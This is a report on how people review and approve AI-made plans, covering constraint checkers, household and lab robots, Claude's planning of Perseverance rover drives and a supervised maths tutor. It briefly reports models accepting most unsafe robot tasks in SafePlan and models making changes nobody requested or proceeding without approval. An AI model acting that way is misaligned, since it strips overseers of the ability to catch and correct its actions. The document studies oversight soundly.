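Suppose Carl is eight years old. Move 3 leaves him alone in the waiting room, but the plan passes because nobody wrote a rule against that. In the *U-Define* study, six people whose jobs involve planning, including a construction superintendent and an accountant, struggled to recall all the rules they follow because they apply many of them automatically. They also assumed the system had information that it lacked. A university programme manager used "one year" to mean a nine-month academic year, but the system interpreted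 it as twelve months.

Five of the six suggested templates or saved protocols for recurring rules. VeriPlan's templates were too rigid as the only way to enter a rule, but a template can also work as a checklist. An empty slot for "who must not be alone?" reminds the user of something she might forget, as the "medicines stopped" slot does in the hospital example.

Some rules don't fit this logic, such as a $3,500 budget, which requires arithmetic. Lee and colleagues recommend that a system check what it can and tell the user which parts it has not formally checked. Otherwise she may assume that a passing result covers everything on her list.

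### RunAgent checks rules without asking

*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires much less of its user. The system carries out a written plan one step at a time. Before it starts, a language model reads the task and lists the constraints a correct answer must meet, including implicit ones. If the request mentioned Carl's age, the model might add a constraint the counsellor had forgotten.

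After a step that narrows down the answer, such as choosing a time for a meeting, RunAgent picks out the constraints the step could break. It calls a model once to explain whether the step breaks a constraint, and again to turn that explanation into a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, RunAgent repeats the step with the reason attached. The user can supply facts and constraints in advance, for example that someone who is busy until noon is free at noon. The user can also read the log and give feedback, but RunAgent never stops to ask for approval.

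| | VeriPlan | RunAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | The user's request, translated by a model | A model's reading of the task, plus any the user adds |
| Confirmation | The user ticks each rule | None |
| Test | A model checker tests the whole plan | A language model judges each step as the plan runs |
| After repeated failures | The user changes rules or sliders | A model answers without further checks |

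On 1,000 calendar problems, GPT-4o alone found the expected meeting time in 58.3% of cases. RunAgent, which also used GPT-4o, found it in 75.4% without the constraint checks and 81.1% with them. The checks helped, but most of the improvement came from other parts of the system, such as running the steps separately and using code for calculations. The experiment did not test whether having a person confirm the constraints would raise the score further.

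Calendar problems suit this approach because the prompt contains everyone's appointments, and a wrong answer in a test does no harm. But if a consequential step keeps failing its checks, an unchecked answer is a poor fallback. The task may be too difficult for the model, or two constraints may conflict. A designer could have the workflow ask the user to confirm the step instead. This would interrupt the user only for steps that the checks could not settle, and she would see which constraint was causing the trouble.

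## Robots that show their plan in words and wait

VeriPlan only displays its plans on a screen, but a robot carries its plan out, and a mistake can break a glass or hurt someone. Some robots therefore first show the user a language plan, a proposed sequence of actions in ordinary words that people can read without knowing anything about robotics. But a phrase like "pour the milk" doesn't specify heights, angles or forces. Software has to supply these, often after the user has approved the language plan.

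### From a request to a motion

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Task Planning with Language Models*, describe a robot arm that makes milk drinks with the help of GPT-4. An order for milk with taro, a starchy root, passes through four forms:

| Form | Example | What a person could correct here |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "May I have a cup of milk with taro?" | A misheard order |
| Language plan | Get an empty cup, add taro, add milk, put the cup in the finished place | A missing or misplaced step |
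| Skill calls | Grasp the cup at this position, pour milk at that position | A wrong ingredient or position |
| Motion | The arm moves and tilts | Nothing, except by stopping the arm |

GPT-4 writes the language plan from the order, a list of ingredients and the recipes for three simple drinks. For each step, a second GPT-4 call chooses a skill from a ready-made library, such as grasping a cup or pouring. A vision model estimates the rough position of each object from a camera image. The skill determines the remaining details of the movement. For example, the pouring skill tilts further for milk than for matcha.

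The robot handled all ten test orders correctly, including one for passion fruit milk, which it turned down because it had no passion fruit. A designer could put a confirmation point between any two rows of the table, but this robot has none. It starts as soon as the plan is ready, though the user can interrupt it with a new order.

*InteLiPlan* (Ly, Lu and Havoutis, 2024) describes household robots that stop when a check fails. Software tests whether the camera can see the requested object and whether the arm has a free path to it, and the language model receives both results as text. If the object is out of sight, the robot says so and asks for guidance. The user might reply that it is in the cupboard, and the model then adds a step to open the cupboard. The robot also asks when a request is unclear, for instance if it sees two objects that match.

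Ly and colleagues ran ten trials of each kind on two real robots. Both robots planned correctly in every trial where nothing went wrong or the object was out of sight. When the object was first out of sight and then out of reach, they planned correctly in nine trials out of ten. The user has few questions to answer, but if a wrong plan passes both checks, the robot carries it out before anyone has read it.

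### Correcting a plan learned from one video

*A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025) describes a robot that does wait for the user to approve its plan. The user first records one video demonstration of a task, such as pouring water from a jug into a glass. Software tracks her hand and the objects, and records where the jug's spout is relative to the glass whenever her hand slows down or changes direction. The robot later moves the jug through the same relative positions, so it can still pour if the glass is somewhere else.

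The software stores the result as a behaviour tree, a branching diagram that robots use to run a task. A signal starts at the root, and control nodes route it along the branches to nodes that carry out actions or test conditions. Each node returns success, failure or "still running", which determines what the control nodes do next. For example, a tree can make the robot try a second grasp if the first one fails.

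Merlo and colleagues' trees are simpler. They have no conditions and are sequences of two actions: opening or closing the gripper, and moving the arm through a series of positions. Language models can also write such trees from scratch. In *ROS-LLM* (Mower, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a model builds one from a typed request and a library of actions, but the user gives feedback only after each run.

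Raw positions would mean little to most users, so Merlo and colleagues' software turns each one into three labels: the nearest named point on the other object, the height, and the rotation to the nearest 45 degrees. The labels for a cup on a plate might be "plate center, touching, turning 90°". The user reads the tree on a screen and asks for changes aloud. GPT-4o edits the labels, and she reads the new version and can restore the previous one. The robot doesn't move until she sends it the final plan.

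If GPT-4o has changed or added a position, the software has to turn its labels back into numbers:

| Label for height | What it means when the software describes the video | What the robot aims for if the model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Above | More than 1 cm above the named point | 15 cm above |
| Touching | Within 1 cm | The exact height of the point |
| Below | More than 1 cm below | 15 cm below |

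The first pouring plan failed. The vision software had wrongly placed the spout below the glass's right rim, so the jug hit the glass. A researcher then asked the system to pour without touching the glass and to tilt the jug back afterwards. The model changed "below" to "above" and added a final upright position, and the pouring worked. When she asked for less water, the model reduced the largest tilt from 90 to 60 degrees, though she had not specified an angle.

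In the other test, the robot had to wipe a tray with a sponge, but the plan contained "above" and "below" instead of "touching". The arm lifted the sponge off the tray and later pressed it down with more than 60 newtons, roughly the weight of six kilograms. Once the user explained that the task was to clean a tray with a sponge, the model corrected the heights. It also set the arm's stiffness to low, which makes the arm push less hard when something blocks it.

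A rough calculation suggests that most of the improvement probably came from the corrected heights, not the lower stiffness. If the arm acts like a spring, 60 newtons at the medium stiffness of 1,500 newtons per metre means the arm was aiming 4 cm below the point it could reach. With the same error, the low setting of 1,000 would still have produced 40 newtons.

Ten people then tried the system, four of whom had never programmed a robot. Each started with a plan that wiped only the top part of the tray and had to change it to clean the whole surface. One person listed, in order, nine points for the sponge to touch, while another just asked the system to complete the cleaning. The ten people made 24 requests, an average of 2.4 each, and all ended up with a plan that worked.

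The participants were satisfied with 17 of the 24 changes, partly satisfied with four and dissatisfied with three. In the four partial cases, the model had made only some of the requested changes or had added others that nobody asked for. After the three unsatisfactory changes, participants restored the previous plan and tried again.

People read the revised plans closely enough to object to seven of the 24, and an experimenter who reviewed them all mostly agreed with their ratings. But the participants knew the plan needed work, and they had to rate every change. The study included no planted errors, so it doesn't measure how often people catch mistakes. Unrequested changes are probably the easiest to miss, since a user who asked for two extra corners will look for those and not for a different angle in step 3.

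Some wrong changes are also hard to recognise. Merlo and colleagues tested 20 requests to pour more or less water, and the model handled 17 properly. One of its failures was "Could you leave a little less space in the glass?", which is a request for more water. The model reduced the tilt instead of increasing it. To catch this, a user would have to work out that a smaller angle pours less water.

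### How well people notice a faulty plan

Even experts miss some errors when they check a robot's plan. *Context-Aware Language Understanding in Human-Robot Dialogue with LLMs* (Stoyanchev, Farag and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household robot that showed each plan as a list of commands and asked "Is this right?" Four of the researchers, who had practised with these commands, gave the robot 484 instructions and corrected 20% of its plans. In one case, the expert removed the first step of a plan, which was to pick up an egg the robot was already holding. A later check found that the experts had missed some errors in plans made partway through a task. People who had not built the system would probably have missed more.

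One difficulty is that familiar words can mean something different for a robot. In *PerceptTwin* (2026), people predicted whether a robot's plans would succeed, including one to put a mug in the fridge. A person can pick up the mug and then open the fridge with the other hand, but a one-armed robot has to open the fridge first. The participants knew the robot had one arm, but "pick up" still made them think of what a person with two hands can do.

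In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the plan helps. They asked 35 people to plan a kitchen task, such as setting a table, for a two-armed robot. Each person used three versions of the system. One hid the plan, one showed its main steps, and one showed every step and let the user edit it. In all three, users could watch a simulated run before the robot moved.

Showing only the main steps of the plan did not significantly improve people's sense of control or their understanding of the system compared with hiding the plan. Letting people edit the plan improved both, but it felt like more work than seeing only the main steps. Task success did not differ significantly between the three versions. Perhaps users found most of the problems by watching the simulation, so the written plan added little.

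Users also leave things out of their own instructions. In *ImageInThat* (2025), people who instructed a robot in text omitted 2.0 steps on average, compared with 1.26 when they edited pictures of the scene, though the total number of errors was about the same with both methods. If the model follows an incomplete instruction faithfully, the user may well approve the plan because it matches what she asked for.

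### Asking only when unsure

Instead of showing every plan, a robot could ask a specific question when it is unsure what to do. KnowNo, a method from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, does this with a statistical guarantee. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists possible actions, and the system adds an option for anything not on the list. The model then gives each option a score:

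| Option | Score | At least 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | Yes |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.30 | Yes |
| Put both bowls in the microwave | 0.10 | No |
| Something not on this list | 0.05 | No |

With a cut-off of 0.25, two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the user means. If only the plastic bowl had reached 0.25, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

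The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses past examples to decide how many options to keep. It has four steps:

1. Collect example situations and label the correct action in each. Ren and colleagues used 400.
2. For each example, subtract the model's score for the correct action from 1. The result is high if the model gave the right action a low score.
3. Choose a tolerated failure rate ε, say 15%. Sort the 400 results from lowest to highest and take the one at position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is position 341. Call this value q̂.
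4. In a new situation, keep every option that scores at least 1 − q̂.

If q̂ is 0.75, the cut-off is 0.25. The guarantee is then

P(the correct action is among the options kept) ≥ 1 − ε.

This works because a new situation from the same source as the examples is equally likely to land at any of 401 places in the sorted list. Its chance of landing no higher than q̂ is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. That figure is an average over all the example sets Ren and colleagues might have collected, so they lower the cut-off slightly, which keeps more options and gives the guarantee a 99% chance of holding for the set they actually have. For tasks with several steps, they use the lowest score that any correct step received, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

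The model's scores don't have to be accurate, but with a worse model, more options tend to pass the cut-off, so the robot asks more often. On kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, KnowNo needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with GPT-3.5. In a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. These older models were unsure most of the time, so asking only when unsure saved the user few questions.

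The guarantee still allows failures that nobody has a chance to stop. If several options remain and none is right, the user can halt the robot, but if only one option remains and it is wrong, the robot carries it out without asking.

KnowNo also assumes that the user always answers correctly, which means a catch rate of 100% whenever the robot asks. If the user chose the wrong bowl in one question out of ten, the success rate of a robot that asks in 67% of cases could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points. However, the user can't answer a choice between two bowls with an automatic "yes".

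The main assumption is that new situations resemble the examples. If a designer collects the examples in an office kitchen and the robot works in a family home, the guarantee no longer applies. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses the same method to translate instructions into temporal logic. It lost its guarantee on unfamiliar types of instruction but still performed reasonably well.

Later work tries to adapt the method to new surroundings. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman (2026) proposes measuring a feature that changes, such as traffic density, and generating artificial examples to match. The cut-off then includes a margin for the difference between artificial and real data. The designer must know in advance which feature will change. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains the planning model for use with conformal prediction.

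KnowNo can act or ask, but it can't refuse. Asking the user which object she meant doesn't help if the request itself is dangerous. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) adds rejection as a third choice. That seems necessary, because in *SafePlan* (2025) models without extra safety checks accepted between 61.3% and 85.8% of 494 unsafe robot tasks.

### What the approved words leave out

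KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action but not the motion that follows. On a real kitchen robot, 87% of its plans were right, which met the target of 85%, but only 76% of the tasks succeeded. About one in eight correct plans still failed. Ren and colleagues say the guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out every action the model proposes.

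The same problem affects any plan that a user approves in words. The words may leave out the force. Even the corrected sponge plan says only "touching" and "low" stiffness, so most users can't tell how hard the arm will press. The words may also leave out distances. In Merlo and colleagues' system, "above" can describe a spout 2 cm or 15 cm over the rim. If the model mistakenly changed a sponge's height to "below", the arm would aim 15 cm beneath the surface of the tray.

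Perception errors are the hardest to see in a plan. Li and colleagues give the example of a vision model that mistakes milk for taro jam. A customer who ordered taro would rightly approve the step "add taro", but the robot would add milk.

Approving a language plan therefore confirms the purpose and order of the steps, but it can't establish that the motion is safe. Better labels help because the ones that describe the video come from the measurements, so they can reveal a measurement error. In the pouring test, the researcher corrected the plan after it had failed, but the screen had already shown the jug "below" the rim, and a careful reader could have asked how it would pour from there. A plan that only said "pour the water" would have given no hint of the error.

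Another solution is to have someone else approve the motion. In the user study for *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), participants heard the main steps of the plan. An experimenter saw each physical action on a laptop just before it ran and could block it if it would take the robot somewhere unsafe. Having an expert approve each step suits a laboratory, but a family with a household robot has no experimenter to do this.

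### Previews, simulations and automatic checks

Software can check some of what a plan in words leaves out. InteLiPlan, for example, tests whether the robot has a free path. On 101 household instructions, InteLiPlan planned 83% correctly and carried out 82%. SayCan, an earlier Google system with a much larger model, planned 84% correctly and carried out 74%. Ly and colleagues plausibly credit the path check for InteLiPlan's smaller gap between planning and execution, although the two systems ran in different set-ups. The check can't detect a mislabelled carton of milk, because the arm can still reach it.

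Pictures can show the user details of a plan that a sentence leaves out. In *GenComUI* (2025), a robot drew its understanding of a task on a screen while the user explained the task, and people could easily check whether it had the directions right. *ReachVox* (2025) looked at previews that show a robot arm as a series of semi-transparent poses. In a six-person pilot, these previews made it clear how much space the arm would take up, but the overlapping poses hid parts of the work area.

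A physics simulation also shows what happens to the objects. With Schroder and colleagues' system, a user can see whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin falls in or slides off the side. Before the simulation starts, software checks that the gripper is close enough to grasp each object and adjusts the plan if the arms would collide. A simulation like this would probably have shown the jug hitting the glass.

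But in that system, the planner and the simulation get the positions of objects from the same camera. If the camera puts a glass 5 cm too far left, the simulated arm picks it up and the real arm misses it. The simulation can reveal mistakes in the plan, but not in the shared camera data. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a simulated test guarantees nothing until someone has measured how far the simulator's results differ from real ones.

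*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) checks only the text of the plan. It first translates the task into the same temporal logic that VeriPlan uses. A language model then examines each action together with its neighbours, and keeps, moves or removes it, or adds a missing step. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea pours the tea twice and never adds any tea to the water. The corrected plan adds a tea bag and pours once.

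On household tasks, with Claude as the checker, the average number of order errors per plan fell from 16.48 to 9.47. The number of missing steps hardly changed, going from 10.28 to 10.17. These counts exaggerate the faults because they come from comparing each plan with a reference plan position by position, so one missing step at the start can make every later step count as misplaced. The original plans also came from a very small model, and a current one would make fewer errors.

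The logic helped little, since order errors rose only to 9.80 without it. This may be because the formulas can be too weak. The formula for tea requires the robot to heat water, add tea and serve, but in any order, so a robot could satisfy it by serving the tea before heating the water.

VerifyLLM doesn't check force or geometry either. The step "pour hot water" passes whether the spout is over the cup or next to it. VerifyLLM also rewrites the plan, so it should run before the user approves the plan, or the robot will carry out a version she hasn't approved.

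### Changing the request while the robot is moving

A user may also change her mind after the robot has started. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a customer ordered milk with taro, then asked for boba (tapioca pearls) as well when the arm was already holding the cup. GPT-4 received the new order with a list of the completed steps and planned the rest of the drink. The team tried five such changes, each at three different points, and the new plans were correct except that two included an unnecessary step to stir in matcha powder.

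The drinks robot starts on the new plan without asking. Magentic-UI, the web agent described earlier, asks the user to approve any change to an accepted plan, and Stoyanchev and colleagues' results suggest that robots should too. They compared plans by GPT-5 mini with the experts' corrected versions:

| When the user gave the instruction | Plans that matched exactly |
|---|---|
| After the robot had finished a task | 74% |
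| In the middle of a task that was going well | 50% |
| In the middle of a task, after a step had failed | 42% |

The last two rows are each based on fewer than 40 cases. The test was also strict, since picking up the wrong one of two potatoes counted as an error. Stoyanchev and colleagues chose a small model to keep the robot fast and cheap, so a larger one would probably do better. Li and colleagues' robot had an easier task, because it only made drinks and had recipes to follow.

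It helped to let the model write "continue" instead of repeating the remaining steps of the old plan. Without this option, only 24% of its plans were correct after an interruption to a task that was going well.

Plans made partway through a task are also the ones in which the experts overlooked errors, so reviewers seem to be least reliable on the same plans as the model. To judge such a plan, a reviewer has to remember what the robot has already done and what it is holding. The approval screen could list both next to the remaining steps.

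Stoyanchev and colleagues' simulated robot takes new instructions only between actions. A real arm may be tilting a jug when the user speaks, and if it freezes there to wait for her approval, the water keeps pouring. It has to tilt the jug back first, and the designer needs to build in that movement beforehand because there is no time to ask about it.

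## The Mars rover drives planned by a model and approved by engineers

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres along the rim of Jezero Crater on 8 December 2025 and another 246 metres two days later. Claude, Anthropic's language model, had planned most of both routes. According to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), these were the first drives on another world planned by an AI. Engineers at the laboratory, which operates the rover for NASA, reviewed each plan before sending it to Mars. After that, they couldn't intervene because the rover was too far away.

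### Why nobody can steer from Earth

In December 2025, a radio signal took about twenty minutes to reach Mars. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, at an average of about 98 metres an hour. If an engineer had seen an image of soft sand ahead and sent a stop command at once, the rover would have driven another 65 metres during the 40 minutes that the image and the command spent in transit. The delay varies with the positions of the planets, from roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). Even at the shortest delay, the rover would have driven another 13 metres before the command arrived.

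Human drivers therefore plan each route in advance. They study the terrain and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. They send the whole plan and find out later how it went. A mistake can be permanent, as it was in 2009 when an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

By the rule from the start of this report, reviewing each drive is easily worth the cost. If a review takes $10,000 of staff time and a lost rover costs $2 billion, the reviews pay for themselves by saving one rover in every 200,000 drives. They also add little delay, because the team has to send its commands in batches anyway.

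### From orbital images to rover commands

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives the fullest account of how Claude planned the routes. JPL's engineers first gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, data and experience collected over years of driving the rover. Claude used images from a camera orbiting Mars and data on the slope of the ground to identify features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised the route and revised the waypoints.

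The segments were probably building blocks rather than the final commands, since NASA describes a map of the second route with only seven waypoints.

Claude wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers developed for Spirit and its twin, Opportunity. The language is based on XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. The command file is the intermediate representation in this workflow, and it is much more exact than a robot's plan in ordinary words, which leaves out distances and forces. Human drivers use the same language, so JPL could test and review Claude's routes with its existing tools.

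### What a simulation can tell the approver

It is hard to tell from a command file where the rover will end up, so JPL's team ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables in its telemetry, the data a vehicle sends back about its own state, such as its position or tilt. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route, and that the team uses it every day. The engineers therefore presumably know where its predictions tend to go wrong.

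This is good evidence that the rover will process the commands and attempt the intended route, but weaker evidence that the ground is safe. Like the simulated kitchen, the digital twin can't reveal errors in the data it starts from, however many variables the team checks. If a patch of loose sand is missing from the map, the simulated rover will drive over that spot without trouble.

Experienced drivers make this kind of mistake too. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a hill on the crater rim that JPL's planners expected to be easy. It was only moderately steep, and it looked like ground that Perseverance and another rover, Curiosity, had crossed before. But the soil gave the wheels very little grip, and many drives ended early. A simulation that assumed ordinary soil would also have predicted an easy climb.

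One remedy is to simulate a plan many times under different conditions. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, do this for a simulated Moon rover that must drill at three sites and reach its goal within 24 hours. A conventional search algorithm makes the plan. Ho and colleagues ran one plan 200 times with randomly varying speeds, and the rover finished in time in 99.5% of the runs. That figure is more useful to an approver than the result of a single run, at least if the assumed range of speeds is realistic.

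In this system, the language model only answers questions about the plan and reruns the planner on request. A scientist can ask what happens if the rover visits the sites in a different order. In one example the answer was 24.45 hours, which is over the limit. Another model judged 90.9% of the assistant's answers faithful to the planner's results, compared with 26.7% when the assistant had no tools or documents. The assistant was reliable when users asked for a single fact or a new run, but less so when they asked for an explanation, so an approver has more reason to trust its figures than its explanations. Depending on how a question was worded, it sometimes misdescribed how the planner weighs the amount of ice at a site against uncertainty about that amount.

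### The sand ripples beside the corridor

JPL's engineers found that Claude's routes needed only minor changes, and Anthropic describes one of them. The route went through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the images from orbit. The drivers split the route more precisely there than Claude had.

JPL's announcement, however, says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. That can't be entirely right if the reviewers had ground-level images and Claude didn't. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* also suggests a difference, since it says that human drivers planned the first part of the second drive using the rover's images of the surface ahead. JPL may have meant only that human planners use the same orbital data.

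The review was useful because the engineers knew something Claude didn't. If they had seen only what Claude saw, they could have corrected its reasoning but might also have missed the ripples. A second model checking the same orbital images would have had the same problem. A doctor reviewing a draft summary contributes in the same way when they remember bleeding that the draft left out.

JPL could also give Claude the ground-level images. This would probably improve its routes and leave the engineers less to correct. Their review would then be mainly a second opinion, and it would be easier to approve a route without looking closely.

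The engineers' advantage also shrinks with distance, because the rover's cameras show nearby ground much better than ground a kilometre away. JPL hopes AI will help with drives of a kilometre or more. The team would have to approve the far end of such a drive mostly from orbital images, which the model would also have.

Plans that cover several days raise a similar difficulty. Verma, a roboticist at JPL, has described planning three Martian days of driving at once. The team had to assess three times as many path segments in a single planning day, without knowing exactly where each day's drive would end.

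### Who decides what during a drive

Although nobody on Earth could intervene, the rover did not follow the plan blindly. Its AutoNav software photographs the ground ahead, looks for hazards and chooses a path around them. On the second drive, the decisions were divided roughly like this:

| Decision | Who or what made it | Main information |
|---|---|---|
| Where to go | The mission's planners | Scientific goals |
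| The opening stretch | Human drivers | Images from the rover |
| Waypoints for the rest | Claude, with a review by engineers | Orbital images and slope data, plus ground images for the reviewers |
| The exact path | AutoNav | Images taken during the drive |
| Whether to stop early | The rover's automatic protections | Wheel slip, motor current and similar readings |

The engineers therefore approved a route with some room for variation. AutoNav may only choose paths inside "keep-in zones", shown as pale green boxes on NASA's map, and human planners can also mark areas that it must avoid. The rover's actual track stayed very close to Claude's route. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the alternatives that AutoNav evaluated, and drivers study these afterwards to understand its choices.

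When a reading goes outside its limits, the rover stops and waits for new commands. This makes a poor route more likely to waste a day than to wreck the rover, but it depends on limits that people set beforehand. In late 2024, Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that it often couldn't measure its movement by comparing images, and two drives stopped early as a result. Maimone and colleagues report that for the next drive, the drivers switched off the standard protection and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They knew from the rover's design that it could still free itself after spinning its wheels for that distance without moving forward, and the ground had proved firm.

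That was probably a sensible decision, but a reviewer who looked only at the route on the map would have missed it. When nobody can interrupt a plan, reviewers need to approve its stopping rules as well as its route.

### Two successes and an estimate

Two successful drives are very little evidence about how often Claude's routes are safe. If one route in five would get the rover stuck, both drives would still succeed 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). To be 95% confident that fewer than one route in a hundred fails, the team would need about 300 successes in a row. The two demonstrations make up about 1% of the 45.22 kilometres Perseverance had driven by October 2026 (Farkas, 2026, *NASA's Perseverance Just Broke The Off-World Driving Record, While Mostly Steering Itself*).

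The drives tested Claude, the engineers and AutoNav together. If a reviewer had removed a waypoint that led into deep sand, the drive would have looked just as successful to outsiders. JPL and Anthropic have described one edit, but they have not said how many there were or how many problems the review missed, so the share of problems it caught is unknown.

Nearly everything public about the planning comes from JPL, which ran the demonstration, and Anthropic, which sells the model. Both have reasons to present it favourably, although Anthropic did disclose the edit. There still seem to be no independent figures. *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, August 2026) mentions only the two December drives. The technical paper by Maimone and colleagues covers the period of those drives but doesn't discuss them. A November 2026 paper by Ho and colleagues, some of whom are at a NASA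 centre, cites only JPL's press release for AI-planned drives on Mars.

In *EgoPathBench* (2026), a test on Earth, ten models planned routes from a single ground-level image. On three kinds of task, the first leg was acceptable in 89% to 96% of routes, but the whole route was acceptable in only 49% on one kind and fewer than 10% on the other two. Claude had better information for the Mars drives and revised its work, so its error rate was probably much lower. But even a 1% chance of error in each of 25 ten-metre segments would make about 22% of routes unsafe somewhere, so a reviewer should check the later segments as carefully as the first.

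JPL could measure much of this without risking the rover. It could ask Claude to plan routes from the orbital data alone over ground that Perseverance has already crossed, then compare them with what the rover found there. It could also move a few waypoints into known sand and see whether reviewers notice.

The claimed benefit is uncertain too. Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers estimate Claude will cut route-planning time in half, without giving the number of hours behind the estimate. It's unclear whether the estimate includes the time to prepare Claude's information and review its routes. By comparison, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that a paper found a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10% from a different AI system, which plans on board the rover and has been in use since late 2023.

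Any time saved would help JPL. Between September 2024 and December 2025, 25 people left the team that operates the rover's driving, arm and sampling systems. They made up 53.2% of the team, and JPL replaced only 40% of them because of budget cuts. Anthropic also expects drivers to need less training time. That could weaken the review, because drivers learn to recognise a dangerous corridor partly by planning routes themselves.

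## A maths tutor whose every message was approved by a person

In a 2025 school trial, 17 maths tutors reviewed 3,617 chat messages written by LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching. They reviewed the messages one at a time, most of them a few short sentences, while a student waited for each reply. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the trial. Eedi runs a maths platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use in lessons.

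### From a wrong answer to a reply

Students on the platform work through short units of multiple-choice questions. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. Eedi has linked every wrong answer to a common misconception, so the one a student picks gives a good idea of why she went wrong.

In the paper's sample exercise, a student called Rose has to find the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2. The answer is 16. Suppose she picks 0, because she works out 8 − 8 and forgets that subtracting a negative number means adding. Her mistake opens a chat, and each message in it goes through four steps:

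1. The platform fills a template with the question, Rose's answer, an explanation of her misconception and the conversation so far.
2. LearnLM drafts a reply, perhaps "What do you get if you multiply −4 by −2?"
3. A tutor approves the draft, edits it or writes a new one. Her instructions are to change it until she would be happy to send it as her own.
4. The platform sends the message, and Rose's answer starts the next round.

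After the chat, Rose tries the same question again.

Part of the prompt is tailored to the student. The template contains her first name, her year group and her predicted quiz score. Because that score is 86%, her prompt instructs the model to help with more advanced concepts, while a weaker student's prompt would ask for brief, simple language. Each draft also depends on what she has just written. The other rules are the same for everyone. The model should ask one short question at a time and never give away the answer. The platform selects the misconception to discuss and the next exercise.

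### Three kinds of help

The researchers randomly assigned 91 students, aged 13 to 15, to pre-written hints and 74 to tutoring. Whenever a student in the tutoring group made a mistake, the platform chose at random between a tutor writing alone and a tutor supervising LearnLM. A student could get both kinds of chat over the seven weeks, and the same tutors provided both.

| What the student did after the help | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor |
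|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the next try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Resolved the misconception by the end of the unit | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

The ranges are 95% credible intervals. Each has a 95% chance of containing the true value, given the data and the researchers' statistical model.

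Both kinds of chat clearly helped students fix the immediate mistake more than hints did. In the next unit, which covers a new topic, students did 5.5 percentage points better after a chat with the supervised model than after one with a human tutor alone. The interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so there may be no advantage, or one twice as large. The LearnLM team estimated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better.

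That figure may somewhat overstate the certainty of the result. The 704 chats compared came from at most 74 students, and the researchers describe no adjustment for several chats with the same student. They did adjust for how well each student did before the trial.

The comparison also covers only students who started the next unit on the same day, which happened after 376 of 504 chats with a human tutor (75%) and 328 of 467 with supervised LearnLM (70%). Chats with LearnLM were longer on average, Eedi's Bibi Groot said in an article carried by the US broadcaster KRDO. If the longer chats left some slower students no time for the next unit, LearnLM's result would look better than it should. At the extreme, if 75% of LearnLM's students had gone on and all the extra ones had failed, its success rate before statistical adjustment would have been 63% instead of 67%, against 62% for human tutors.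 The real effect is probably much smaller, and the gap between 75% and 70% could be chance.

### What the tutors changed

The tutors approved 2,691 drafts, or 74.4%, without any change. With the drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually an emoji, the share rises to 76.4%. The median edit changed 59 characters. The researchers sorted the edits by their apparent purpose:

| Reason for the edit | Share of edits | LearnLM's draft | What the tutor sent |
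|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 44.3% | Confirmed a correct answer and asked the student to explain it | Confirmed the answer and explained it |
| Clarity | 33.6% | Asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant on a graph | Asked how many students were in the class |
| Tone | 19.5% | "Okay 6 is a factor of 6" | "Great 6 is a factor of 6" |

Tutors made so many edits for pace because LearnLM often kept asking questions after the student had understood. One tutor imitated a typical reaction: "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" This was partly due to the prompt, which said that if a student knew the answer, the model could return her to the lesson or dig deeper in case she was guessing. Tutors could often tell which was right when the model couldn't.

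Tutors were also useful because they had information the model lacked, as with the rover's ground-level images. One liked to greet students she had helped before, but LearnLM had no record of earlier chats.

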